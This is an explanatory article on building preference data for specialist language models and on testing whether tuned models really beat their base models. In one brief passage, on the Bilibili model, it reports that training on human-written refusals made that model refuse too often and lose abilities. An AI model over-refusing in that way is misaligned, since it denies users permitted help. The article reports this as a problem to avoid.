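Translation companies already have translation memories, which are databases of source segments and their human-approved translations. Vieira and colleagues used one to make preference pairs for software localisation into Brazilian Portuguese and Korean. Their base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, translated each English segment. They labelled its draft as rejected and the stored translation as chosen, without checking that the stored translation was better. Post-edits provide similar pairs, but the chosen text is a corrected version of the rejected draft.

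In the pair that contrasts "gravar mudanças" with "armazenar as alterações", both sentences begin "Pressione o botão Salvar para", so the preference part of the loss acts only on the words after that opening and teaches the model the client's choice of verb and noun. Other drafts may also differ from the approved text in word order, formality or accuracy, and the method treats the approved text as better in every such difference. That is reasonable if the translation memory is consistent and up to date, but Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always.

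The training method was CPO, which includes an SFT term. The table compares CPO with SFT on the same number of segments and on the full translation memory.

| Model | Training segments | COMET, Portuguese | COMET, Korean | BLEU, Portuguese | BLEU, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (instruction-tuned) | none | 77.28 | 36.45 | 48.25 | 20.81 |
| SFT | 14,700 | 89.18 | 76.65 | 53.42 | 28.15 |
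| CPO | 14,700 | 95.79 | 85.78 | 59.67 | 45.24 |
| SFT on the full memory | 217,555 (Portuguese), 162,360 (Korean) | 95.98 | 84.30 | 62.45 | 45.80 |

With 14,700 segments, CPO beat SFT by 6.6 COMET points in Portuguese and 9.1 in Korean. With those same segments, CPO almost matched SFT trained on the full translation memory in Portuguese and beat it by 1.5 points in Korean. SFT on the full memory still scored slightly better in both languages on the overlap measures BLEU, chrF++ and TER.

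The rejected drafts therefore seem to greatly reduce the data needed, though by how much is uncertain. The SFT runs followed an earlier study, whose settings Vieira and colleagues matched closely but not exactly, so the rejected drafts may not explain the whole difference. Each CPO result comes from a single run. The appendix lists the scores without significance tests or confidence intervals, and the team left human evaluation to future work. They also didn't measure term accuracy, so the COMET gain doesn't show how often the model used the client's term.

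After the first 1,000 pairs of CPO training, the COMET score for Portuguese was 68.12, nine points below the base model's. But the results for smaller datasets are checkpoints from the same run of 14,700 pairs, and the learning rate rose until about pair 6,400. A complete run designed for 1,000 pairs might do better.

The drafts came from the same model that the team then trained, so at the start of training the rejected answers were ones it would have produced. Stored post-edits can lack this advantage, because they may correct the mistakes of a system the company has since replaced.

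### A strong model's answer against a weak model's

Where no approved text exists, developers can pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's and always label the strong model's answer as chosen. Savage and colleagues did this for one clinical task, pairing GPT-4 summaries with Llama 2 summaries. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chosen answer needn't be good, as long as it is better than the rejected one. Training on pairs of answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved 8-billion-parameter models. The hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality even where SFT on the same weak answers does harm.

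Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, identified a problem with this method. If the same two models write every pair, any habit that distinguishes them also predicts the label. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Then 63% of pairs have bullet points only in the chosen answer. In another 34%, both answers have them or neither does, and a guess is right half the time. Someone who looked only for bullet points would therefore identify the chosen answer in 80% of pairs. In general,

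accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p_chosen − p_rejected|

where the two p values are the shares of answers from each model that have the feature. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this accuracy.

Real answers contain many such clues at once. For answers to the GSM8K maths problems, Curci and colleagues recorded 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and how the final result is marked. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers by these features alone, and tested it on two datasets, each written by a different pair of models. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for one dataset and 100% for the other. However, they had selected one of the datasets to show how extreme the effect can be. Length was another clue in some datasets. Answers from Qwen3-4B were longer than those from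 Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs.

A model can lower the DPO loss on such data by learning the formatting. The formatting differs in the same way across most pairs, so its effects on the model add up, whereas what makes an answer correct varies from problem to problem. As the margins grow, the gradient weight σ(−margin) shrinks, and the pairs may stop contributing much to training before the model has learned much about correctness. A model trained this way on clinical summaries might copy the stronger model's headings and sentence length without learning which findings to include.

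The training results fit this explanation. Curci and colleagues took a dataset of answers from many models, ranked by an LLM judge, and replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. The original data raised the average benchmark score of all six models they trained, by 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The replacement data lowered the average for three of the six, by up to 3 points, and raised it for the others by at most 1.6. Across their experiments, models trained on pairs from two fixed generators were better at telling chosen from rejected answers, with reward accuracy about 27% higher during training, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match.

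The team also tried drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge. This improved results for three of the four models tested, compared with the average for two fixed generators, but all four still did worse than with the judged data. This evidence is indirect because the researchers never removed the style differences while keeping the rest of each pair the same. Ettinger and colleagues also used strong-against-weak pairs for Olmo 3 and found that they complemented judged ones.

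The formula also applies to the localisation data, where human translators wrote every chosen text and Llama-3 wrote every rejected one. But the localisation client wants the model to learn most of the translators' habits, whereas in medicine a habit of the stronger model may have no clinical value.

### Sampled answers ranked by a reward model

Developers can also sample several answers to each prompt and use a reward model to rank them. If all the answers come from one model, the chosen and rejected answers won't differ in style just because they came from different sources. A model trained on these pairs learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including long or elaborate answers if the reward model favours them.

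Li and colleagues built pairs this way for the writing tasks of their small Bilibili model, using a reward model they had trained. For instructions with constraints, such as a required length, people wrote and labelled the pairs. The full set had more than 100,000 pairs.

For unsafe requests, Li and colleagues compared human-written refusals with refusals that the SFT model generated when instructed to refuse, using each as the chosen answers. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning the SFT model gave their wording a low probability. Training on them made the model refuse too often and lose abilities it already had. Li and colleagues report that the self-generated refusals avoided both problems, but they give no refusal rates for the comparison.

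Specialist text raises the same problem, because the model may also assign low probability to an expert's wording. One option would be to have the model write the chosen answer with the required terms in its instructions, then have an expert check it. The chosen and rejected answers would then differ less in incidental style. Li and colleagues tested the idea only on refusals, so it is not known whether it also works for terminology.

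They also found that preference data helped most on tasks where picking the better of two answers is easier than listing everything a correct answer must contain. Their own test had just over 300 prompts, scored out of 3.

| Category | SFT | DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.469 | 2.593 | +0.124 |
| Open-ended questions | 2.695 | 2.735 | +0.040 |
| Following instructions | 2.143 | 2.178 | +0.035 |
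| Mathematics and reasoning | 1.951 | 1.963 | +0.012 |
| Knowledge | 2.218 | 2.123 | −0.095 |
| Average | 2.295 | 2.318 | +0.023 |

Li and colleagues describe knowledge as essentially unchanged, but it fell three-quarters as much as writing improved. With so few prompts in each category, either change could be partly noise. If both are real, they are a concern for specialist text, which needs both good writing and correct facts.

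### General-purpose pairs in a specialist model

Specialist preference pairs are scarce, so some developers use general ones. *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (Kumar, Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from Hitachi for diagnosing vehicle faults. The team continued the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B on automotive text, then ran SFT on about 72,000 examples, 20,000 of them about vehicles, and finally ran DPO on the general-purpose pairs in UltraFeedback.

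On 876 multiple-choice questions from practice material for mechanics' exams, accuracy rose from 44.41% before DPO to 45.32% after it, a gain of eight correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same pretrained model, scored 36.53%, so the specialist model had most of its lead before DPO. The small effect is unsurprising because UltraFeedback wasn't built to contrast right and wrong repairs, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure writing quality. Kumar and colleagues plan to repeat the DPO stage with automotive preference pairs.

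Training on general pairs can also make a model worse at specialist tasks. Wang and colleagues ran DPO on Qwen3-8B, which could already follow instructions, with 35,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a general dataset of human preferences. The model's score rose from 41.29 to 44.94 on PLawBench, a test of practical legal work, but fell from 55.58 to 45.03 on MSLR, which tests legal reasoning over several steps. A 14-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. In medicine, the general pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench from 41.53 to 45.19. HealthBench also gives credit for communicating well and handling uncertainty, which a model is more likely to learn from general preferences than the steps of a legal argument.

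### Pairs built from a written standard

In their own method, Wang and colleagues start with a rule that a good answer should satisfy and build pairs around it. For law, the rules were about 2,000 provisions from Chinese statutes. A language model wrote questions to which a provision might apply, and a pool of models produced 20 answers to each question. An LLM judge scored every answer for compliance with the provision, then scored it again for overall quality without seeing the provision.

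The method keeps a question only if the answers that comply also tend to have higher overall quality. It then checks each possible pair by computing

attribution ratio = gap in compliance / the larger of the gap in compliance and the gap in overall quality

If two answers differ by 4 points in compliance and 5 in overall quality, the ratio is 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the pair passes this check. If they differ by 3 points in compliance and 6 in overall quality, the ratio is 0.5, and the method rejects the pair because much of the difference probably comes from something other than the law.

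DPO on about 6,000 of these pairs raised Qwen3-8B to 47.89 on PLawBench and 61.62 on MSLR. When the team instead paired answers from the same pool at random, the PLawBench score fell to 33.39, about 8 points below the starting model. They suggest that legal answers can be equally fluent while relying on different statutes or exceptions, so a random label often rewards an answer that applies the wrong law.

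Selecting pairs by overall quality alone gave 42.49 on PLawBench, only about one point above the starting score, while selecting by compliance alone gave 44.10. This suggests that a judge of specialist text should know which rule applies. The score was still 46.21 without the two filters, so they contributed less than the rest of the procedure.

In medicine, training on 2,000 pairs built from written criteria brought the HealthBench score to 45.30, almost the same as training on 35,000 general pairs. All these results come from single training runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 also produced both sets of judge scores, so an error in its interpretation of a provision could affect both the compliance score and the quality score meant to check it.

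## How does a paired test show that a gain over the base model is real?

If a DPO model beats its base model on 200 prompts, part of the gain may come from the choice of prompts. Another 200 of the same kind would have given a different gain, or perhaps none. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) therefore treats test items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items and uses it to estimate how the models would compare across that population.

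A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two models would do equally well on the whole population. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis were true. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.02 doesn't mean there is a 2% chance that the models are equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are.

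A significant gain is "real" only in the sense that it would probably persist on other items of the same kind. It might not persist if the model were trained again. The usual formulas also assume that the items are independent. In the invented examples below, the base model is the SFT model that DPO started from.

### Why both models answer the same items

Some discharge notes are harder to write than others, whichever model writes them. If the two models wrote notes for different patients, one model might get the easier cases. If they write notes for the same patients, much of the variation in difficulty cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other. For scores A and B on the same item,

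Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when both models tend to do well on the same items. An unpaired comparison leaves out this term, so it overstates the uncertainty.

Suppose experts rate 300 notes from the base model and 300 from the DPO model on a five-point scale. Each model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the correlation between the two models' ratings is 0.6, and the DPO model's average is 0.10 higher. The covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384.

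| | Paired | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference | 0.64 + 0.64 − 0.768 = 0.512 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |
| Standard error of the mean gain | √(0.512 / 300) = 0.041 | √(1.28 / 300) = 0.065 |
| t (gain divided by standard error) | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| p | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Both columns use the same ratings, but the gain is significant only in the paired analysis. An unpaired study would need 750 notes from each model to be as precise.

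Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models to see how much pairing helps. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was about the same as the variance of one model's score. If the two models have equal variances, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores, so pairing halves the variance of the difference. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, two models with around 50% accuracy must typically differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired test, but by only 8 in a paired one.

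Readers can also use Wang's result to check published accuracies quickly. If a model gets a share q of n questions right, the standard error of its gain over a similar model is roughly √(q(1 − q)/n). Kumar and colleagues' automotive model answered eight more of 876 questions correctly after DPO on general-purpose pairs. The standard error is about 15 questions, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

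### McNemar's test for right and wrong answers

When each answer is simply right or wrong, the whole comparison fits in four cells. Here are invented results for 200 prompts:

| | Base model right | Base model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DPO model right | 110 | 34 |
| DPO model wrong | 16 | 40 |

The DPO model gets 144 prompts right (72%) and the base model 126 (63%). On 150 prompts the two models are both right or both wrong, which gives no evidence about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 50, the discordant items, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models were equally good, each discordant item would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact p-value is the probability that 50 tosses split at least as unevenly as 34 to 16, in either direction:

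p = 2 × [C(50, 34) + C(50, 35) + … + C(50, 50)] / 2⁵⁰ = 0.015

C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 50. An unpaired test on the two accuracies gives p = 0.055, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The gain is (34 − 16)/200, or 9 percentage points. Writing b and c for the two discordant counts, its standard error is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(50 − 1.62) / 200 = 3.5 points

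and the 95% confidence interval is 9 ± 1.96 × 3.5, or about 2 to 16 points. If researchers repeated the study many times with new prompts, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gain. The interval in this example rules out "no gain" at the 5% level but leaves open whether the gain is trivial or large.

McNemar's test can't be calculated from two accuracies alone, because the same accuracies can come from very different numbers of discordant items, meaning questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. In *Labadain-MedQA*, De Jesus and Nunes (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma model with supervised training on medical questions in Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. For one configuration, they report a relative gain of 10.79% over the base model on 325 exam questions, without a significance test. Their accuracies correspond to 158 correct answers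 before tuning and 175 after. This net gain of 17 would be significant with about 65 or fewer discordant questions, but not with 100. Studies should therefore publish the discordant counts, or at least the correlation between the models' scores.

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, used reinforcement learning, not DPO, to tune Qwen3 models and tested them on 1,737 psychiatry questions. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 24.76% to 30.40%, a net gain of 98 correct answers, and McNemar's test gave p = 0.000217. These figures imply about 700 discordant questions, of which roughly 400 were answered correctly only by the tuned model and roughly 300 only by the base model.

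Correct answers before and after tuning were almost uncorrelated, so pairing made the test hardly more sensitive than an unpaired one. Although the total improved, losing about 300 correct answers could matter to a clinic that relied on the old model.

### Choosing a test for other kinds of score

Many measures of specialist text give a number rather than a right or wrong verdict. The choice of test then depends on whether each item has its own score and whether the size of a difference between scores has a clear meaning.

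| Test | Suitable data | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | Right or wrong answers | A discordant item is equally likely to favour either model |
| Paired t-test | A numerical score for each item, such as COMET | The mean difference is zero |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Numerical scores with a few extreme differences | The differences are symmetric around zero |
| Sign test | Wins, losses and ties | A win and a loss are equally likely |
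| Approximate randomisation | Almost any score, including BLEU | Either model could equally well have produced each output |
| Paired bootstrap | Almost any score, including BLEU | The true difference is zero |

Suppose the DPO model's scores on eight notes differ from the base model's by +2, +5, −1, +9, +4, −3, +12 and +7 points. Eight notes are far too few for a real test, but enough to show how the calculations work.

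A paired t-test divides the mean difference, 4.4, by its standard error, 1.8, to give t = 2.47. Comparing this with a t-distribution with 7 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.043. The test assumes that the mean difference would vary roughly normally from sample to sample, which is usually reasonable with hundreds of items even if the individual differences are not normal.

The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs and dropping any zeros. The two losses, −1 and −3, have ranks 1 and 3, which add up to 4 out of a total of 36. If positive and negative signs were equally likely, all 256 patterns of signs would be equally likely, and 14 of them would have rank sums at least this lopsided in either direction. The p-value is therefore 14/256, or 0.055. A single very large difference affects this result much less than it would a mean, because its rank can't exceed eight.

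Approximate randomisation exchanges the two models' outputs on some items and recalculates the overall difference. For a mean, exchanging a pair of outputs reverses the sign of that item's difference. With eight notes, a computer can try all 256 combinations, and 14 of them give a mean at least as far from zero as 4.4, so p is again 0.055. With hundreds of notes there are too many combinations to try, so the computer samples several thousand at random.

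The sign test counts only how many notes improved (six) and how many got worse (two), which gives p = 0.29. It ignores the size of the changes, and the two losses were the smallest and third smallest of the eight. The other three p-values, between 0.043 and 0.055, are almost equally strong evidence, although they fall on both sides of the 0.05 threshold. Researchers should therefore choose the test before they see the results.

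### The dispute over t-tests on five-point ratings

Critics of t-tests on five-point ratings argue that the ratings give only an order. A rise from 2 to 3 might mean that a dangerous note became usable, while a rise from 4 to 5 might mean only that the wording improved, yet both add one point to the total. Relabelling the scale as 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8 would keep the order but could change the mean difference. The ratings also take only five values, so they can't follow a normal distribution.

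Defenders of the t-test reply that it needs only the mean difference to be approximately normal, which a few hundred ratings usually ensure. The test also gives a confidence interval for the average change, which readers want to know, on the same scale as the ratings.

Using the Wilcoxon test doesn't fully answer the critics, because it ranks the differences between ratings and so it too treats a rise from 2 to 3 as equal to a rise from 4 to 5. Only the sign test relies purely on the order of the ratings. But a test that ignores the size of a change can mislead in medicine. Suppose 60 notes improve by one point and 20 get worse by three points. The sign test gives strong evidence that improvement is more common (p < 0.0001), although the mean change is zero and a quarter of the notes are much worse.

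De Jesus and Nunes applied both tests to the same ratings. Two health professionals rated human and machine translations of 100 medical texts, and the researchers averaged the two ratings for each text. The human translations scored higher. For medical accuracy, the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.00010 and the t-test 0.00014; for fluency, the values were 0.000074 and 0.000039. Both tests led to the same conclusion, but almost any test would with differences this large. For smaller gains, it is reasonable to name one test in advance and publish how many notes had each change in score, so that readers can see whether the average includes a few severe losses.

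### Resampling for BLEU and similar scores

A t-test doesn't work for BLEU, because the score for a set of translations is not the average of scores for individual sentences. BLEU pools the counts of matching word sequences across the whole set, and many single sentences have no matching sequence of four words at all. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, proposed the paired bootstrap to deal with this:

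1. Draw 300 sentences at random from a test set of 300, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate both systems' scores on this new set, and record the difference.
3. Repeat the process 1,000 times or more.

Koehn concluded that one system was better if it won at least 95% of the new sets. This one-sided criterion is less strict than the usual two-sided 5% test. To match the two-sided test, researchers can discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the differences and check whether the remaining interval includes zero. The interval also estimates how large the gain might be.

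Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, recommended approximate randomisation instead of the bootstrap. For BLEU, their procedure swaps the two systems' counts for each sentence with a probability of one half, then recalculates BLEU from the mixed counts. If c of R random mixtures give a difference at least as large as the observed one, then p = (c + 1)/(R + 1). This test doesn't need the bootstrap's assumption that the test sentences represent a wider population.

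Riezler and Maxwell also built translation systems that should have been equivalent, and found that a bootstrap test gave lower p-values than randomisation. They concluded that the bootstrap was more likely to declare a difference where none existed. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, noticed that the published bootstrap procedure was in effect one-sided, while the randomisation test was two-sided. Doubling the bootstrap values makes the comparison fair, and the gap almost disappears:

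| Systems compared | Randomisation p | Bootstrap p as published | Bootstrap p doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

Graham and colleagues compared Koehn's paired bootstrap, a standard bootstrap and approximate randomisation on real translation systems. For each metric they tried, the three methods reached the same number of correct conclusions at the 5% level, so the choice among them seems to matter little.

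The choice of metric deserves more attention, because even a precise test is a poor test of quality if its metric tracks quality poorly. The tests agreed with verdicts from human ratings on about 80% of system pairs for Spanish to English, but on only 56% to 62% for English to Spanish.

Researchers still use the paired bootstrap to test preference-tuned models. *CLewR* (Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu, 2026) compares two ways of ordering preference pairs from easy to hard when training translation models with a DPO variant. With 10,000 resamples, the paper's own ordering was significantly better on COMET for two of three models. For the third, Llama 3.1, the average scores differed by less than 0.1 points.

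### Win rates and ties

Experts or LLM judges often compare two outputs directly and may call a tie. The sign test leaves out the ties and applies a binomial test to the rest, as Gao and colleagues did for simplified texts. If the DPO model's notes win 34 comparisons, lose 16 and tie 50, the calculation is the same as in the McNemar example, and p is again 0.015.

Researchers could describe this result as a win rate of 34% of all comparisons, 68% of the decided ones, or 59% if each tie counts as half a win. All three are correct, so a win rate is hard to interpret without the number of ties. Splitting the ties evenly and testing 59 wins against 41 losses gives p = 0.089, because the calculation treats the ties as 50 further coin tosses. Leaving ties out is right for testing which model wins more often. But readers still need to know if the two models' notes are equally good in half the comparisons,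 because that limits how much difference the new model can make.

### Small test sets

Expert marking is expensive, so specialist test sets are often small. The usual confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent values are approximately normal. Miller considers these intervals adequate when there are many questions, and the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the intervals are too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred questions.

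One simulation study used test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for which the models' true accuracies were known. For a single model and 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. In paired comparisons of two models, normal-theory and bootstrap intervals also fell well short of 95% coverage on small test sets.

Suppose a base model and a DPO model answer 30 questions and disagree on four, all of which favour the DPO model. The normal formula gives a gain of 13 points with an interval of about 1 to 26, which looks significant because it excludes zero. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.125, since four coin tosses all land on the same side one time in eight. When the models disagree on five or fewer questions, this test can't reach p < 0.05 even if every disagreement favours the same model.

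Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior, an explicit assumption about which accuracies are plausible before the test. A broad prior worked well at all the sizes they tried. A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one model is better than the other, which a p-value cannot. The result depends partly on the prior, and their simulations used data that largely matched it. When they changed the simulated accuracies, the method usually remained at least as good as the alternatives. The disagreement with Miller has little effect on a COMET comparison over thousands of segments, but it could change the conclusion of a study with 50 expert-marked notes.

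### Effect size, sample size and power

A p-value does not measure the size of a gain. Suppose the 50 discordant prompts in the McNemar example came from a test of 1,550 prompts instead of 200. The p-value would still be 0.015, but the gain would be 1.2 points instead of 9, with an interval of about 0.3 to 2.1.

The clearest effect size is usually the gain itself, in percentage points or rating points, with its interval. Some studies instead divide the mean gain by the standard deviation of the paired differences. For the 300 rated notes, this gives 0.10/0.716 = 0.14, which is small by common conventions. This figure is hard to compare between studies because it is larger when the two models' ratings are more highly correlated, even if the gain in ratings is the same.

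Power is the probability that a test will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. In Koehn's experiments, a Spanish-to-English system scored 2.0 BLEU points higher than a Danish-to-English one on 30,000 sentences. Koehn then compared the two systems on 100 separate samples of 300 sentences each. The Spanish system scored higher in 99 of the samples, but the difference met the 95% criterion in only 65. A team with one such sample would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing a real difference.

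To plan a test with 80% power and a two-sided threshold of 5%, Miller gives a formula that, with one answer per question from each model, comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(A − B) / δ²

where δ is the smallest gain worth detecting. Because δ is squared, halving it requires four times as many items. In Miller's own example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. For right or wrong answers, the variance depends mostly on how often the models disagree:

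| True gain | Prompts needed if 10% are discordant | Prompts needed if 25% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 310 | about 780 |
| 3 points | about 860 | about 2,170 |
| 1 point | about 7,840 | about 19,600 |

Tuning that changes few answers is therefore easier to test than tuning that changes many in both directions, even if the net gain is the same. Many test sets are smaller than these figures. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites 2020 work by Card and colleagues showing that standard test sets were often too small for the gains that papers reported.

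Low power also inflates the gains that reach significance. With the 300 rated notes, a measured gain must be at least 0.08 to be significant. If the true gain were 0.04, only about one study in six would find a significant improvement, and each of those would report at least double the true gain. If journals published mainly significant results, the method would look much better than it is.

Averaging the scores of several answers to each question can increase power without new questions, because a language model's answer usually varies from one attempt to the next. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, averaging reduces the difference needed for significance in a paired test from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

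The ten answers to a question must count as one averaged score, not as ten independent items. Because these averages can fall between right and wrong, a paired t-test or randomisation test replaces McNemar's test. Miller advises against making the model's output less random just to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour being tested. Averaging also can't remove the variation between questions, and it multiplies the work when experts must read every answer.

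### Correcting for several comparisons

A study that tests many measures will probably find a significant difference on one of them by chance. If there is no real difference and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive in k tests is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive in five independent tests is 23%. Riezler and Maxwell calculated that comparing 15 systems with one another takes 105 tests, which raises the probability to 99.5%.

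The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with five tests each p-value must be at most 0.01. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Here are five invented results for a DPO model and its base model:

| Measure | p | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant after correction |
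|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term accuracy | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | Both |
| COMET | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | Holm only |
| Exam accuracy | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | Holm only |
| Style rating | 0.030 | 0.01 | 0.0250 | Neither |
| Fluency rating | 0.200 | 0.01 | not tested | Neither |

Without correction, the differences on four of the measures would be significant. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections both keep the probability of any false positive at 5% or less, even if the measures are related. Every difference that is significant under Bonferroni's is also significant under Holm's, and sometimes others are too, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's except that it is easier to calculate by hand.

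The *evalci* library also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Under this procedure, the first four measures here would count as significant. It suits a broad search for effects to follow up, but is less suitable for deciding whether to use a model in a hospital.

A correction works only if it includes every comparison the researchers made. The library applies its corrections to all pairs of models, not just those the user reports. The same problem arises when researchers test on several metrics. On one set of 2,000 sentences, Riezler and Maxwell found that a revised translation system scored significantly higher than its baseline on NIST, a metric that gives extra weight to informative words, but slightly and non-significantly lower on BLEU. Reporting only the NIST result would be misleading. Teams can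 avoid much of this problem by naming one main metric before testing and treating the others as secondary.

### Why "no significant loss" does not show equality

Developers who use DPO to improve terminology or style also want to know that factual accuracy hasn't fallen. Studies often cite a non-significant difference as evidence that it hasn't, but a test with few enough examples will miss a loss of almost any size.

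Suppose 200 prompts test factual accuracy. Only the base model is right on 22 of them, and only the DPO model is right on 18. Accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.64. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 4, so the result is compatible with no harm or with 8 more wrong answers in every 100.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the DPO model is worse than the base model by at least a set margin. The researchers choose this margin before testing, as the largest loss they would accept, and reject the null hypothesis only if the whole 95% interval for the loss is below it. With a margin of 3 points, the study of 200 prompts fails, because a loss of 8 points is still possible. Suppose a study of 2,000 prompts finds 205 that only the base model gets right and 195 that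 only the DPO model gets right. The estimated loss is then 0.5 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.5, so this study passes.

The number of prompts needed comes from the same formula as before, with the margin in place of δ. If the models are equally good and disagree on 20% of prompts, showing non-inferiority within 3 points with 80% power takes about 1,740 prompts. The margin should depend on how the text will be used, and for a serious error such as a wrong drug dose, even 3 points could be far too wide. It should also be chosen before seeing the interval, because any result would satisfy a wide enough margin.

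An equivalence test sets a limit in both directions, which suits claims that tuning has left some ability unchanged. At the 5% level, it succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the two limits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests with limits fixed in advance, and also compares two samples of output from the same model. The true difference in that comparison is zero, so if the procedure regularly detects a difference, the scoring or the statistics are at fault.

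## Does preference training improve terminology?

The most direct evidence suggests that preference training improves terminology slightly, and that supervised training on the same terms does almost as well. Berger and colleagues raised term accuracy by 2.6 points over their domain-trained baseline with a mix of supervised and preference losses, and by 2.4 points with a purely supervised loss on the terms. Reinforcement learning that rewards the required word has produced larger gains, but mostly in tests where the prompt already contained that word.

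### Choosing between terms that are all valid

Berger and colleagues used English-German translations from the software company SAP. Several machine translation systems had produced the translations over the years, and human translators had corrected them. The researchers kept the sentences in which the machine had used a term from the company dictionary and the translator had replaced it with a different translation of the same English term. This gave 123,518 training examples covering 3,579 English terms. Half of the 2,000 test sentences contain a correction of this kind. The test set's 335 English terms have 4.9 possible translations on average, and choosing among them at random would be right 24.9% of the time.

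The trained model gets no dictionary in its prompt and has to choose terms from the context alone, for example "Übergabe" for a transfer of goods and "Übertragung" for a transfer of data.

The test scores probably understate how well these models would do on ordinary text, because the test contains only terms that an earlier system got wrong. A perfect score is also unattainable, because post-editors sometimes choose different terms in the same situation and the test accepts only the one a particular editor used.

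GPT-4.1, a general model, used valid dictionary terms more often when given the dictionary, but chose the right term less often. Without the dictionary, it used a valid term 86.9% of the time and the right one 43.5% of the time. With the relevant entries in the prompt and an instruction to pick the best option, those figures were 98.2% and 37.1%.

### A loss on the term's tokens only

The team derived their preference loss from IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers. They dropped the reference model, because it would have pulled training back towards the term choices they wanted to change. Their results are therefore not a test of standard DPO. The loss uses average log-probabilities per token instead of sums:

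gap = average log-probability of the chosen tokens − average log-probability of the rejected tokens

Training moves this gap towards 1/(2β), which is 2 nats at their β of 0.25. Once the gap is more than 1 nat from this target, the loss grows linearly with the distance, rather than quadratically as in IPO, which stops pairs far from the target from dominating a training step.

The averages can cover the whole sentence or only the term's tokens. Suppose a 20-token translation differs from its correction only in a two-token term. The term-only loss targets a total gap of 4 nats, which makes the right term about 55 times as likely as the wrong one. The whole-sentence loss targets 40 nats, although 18 tokens are the same in both versions. Nearly all of that gap has to come from an extreme preference for the right term or from unintended changes in the probabilities of the shared words.

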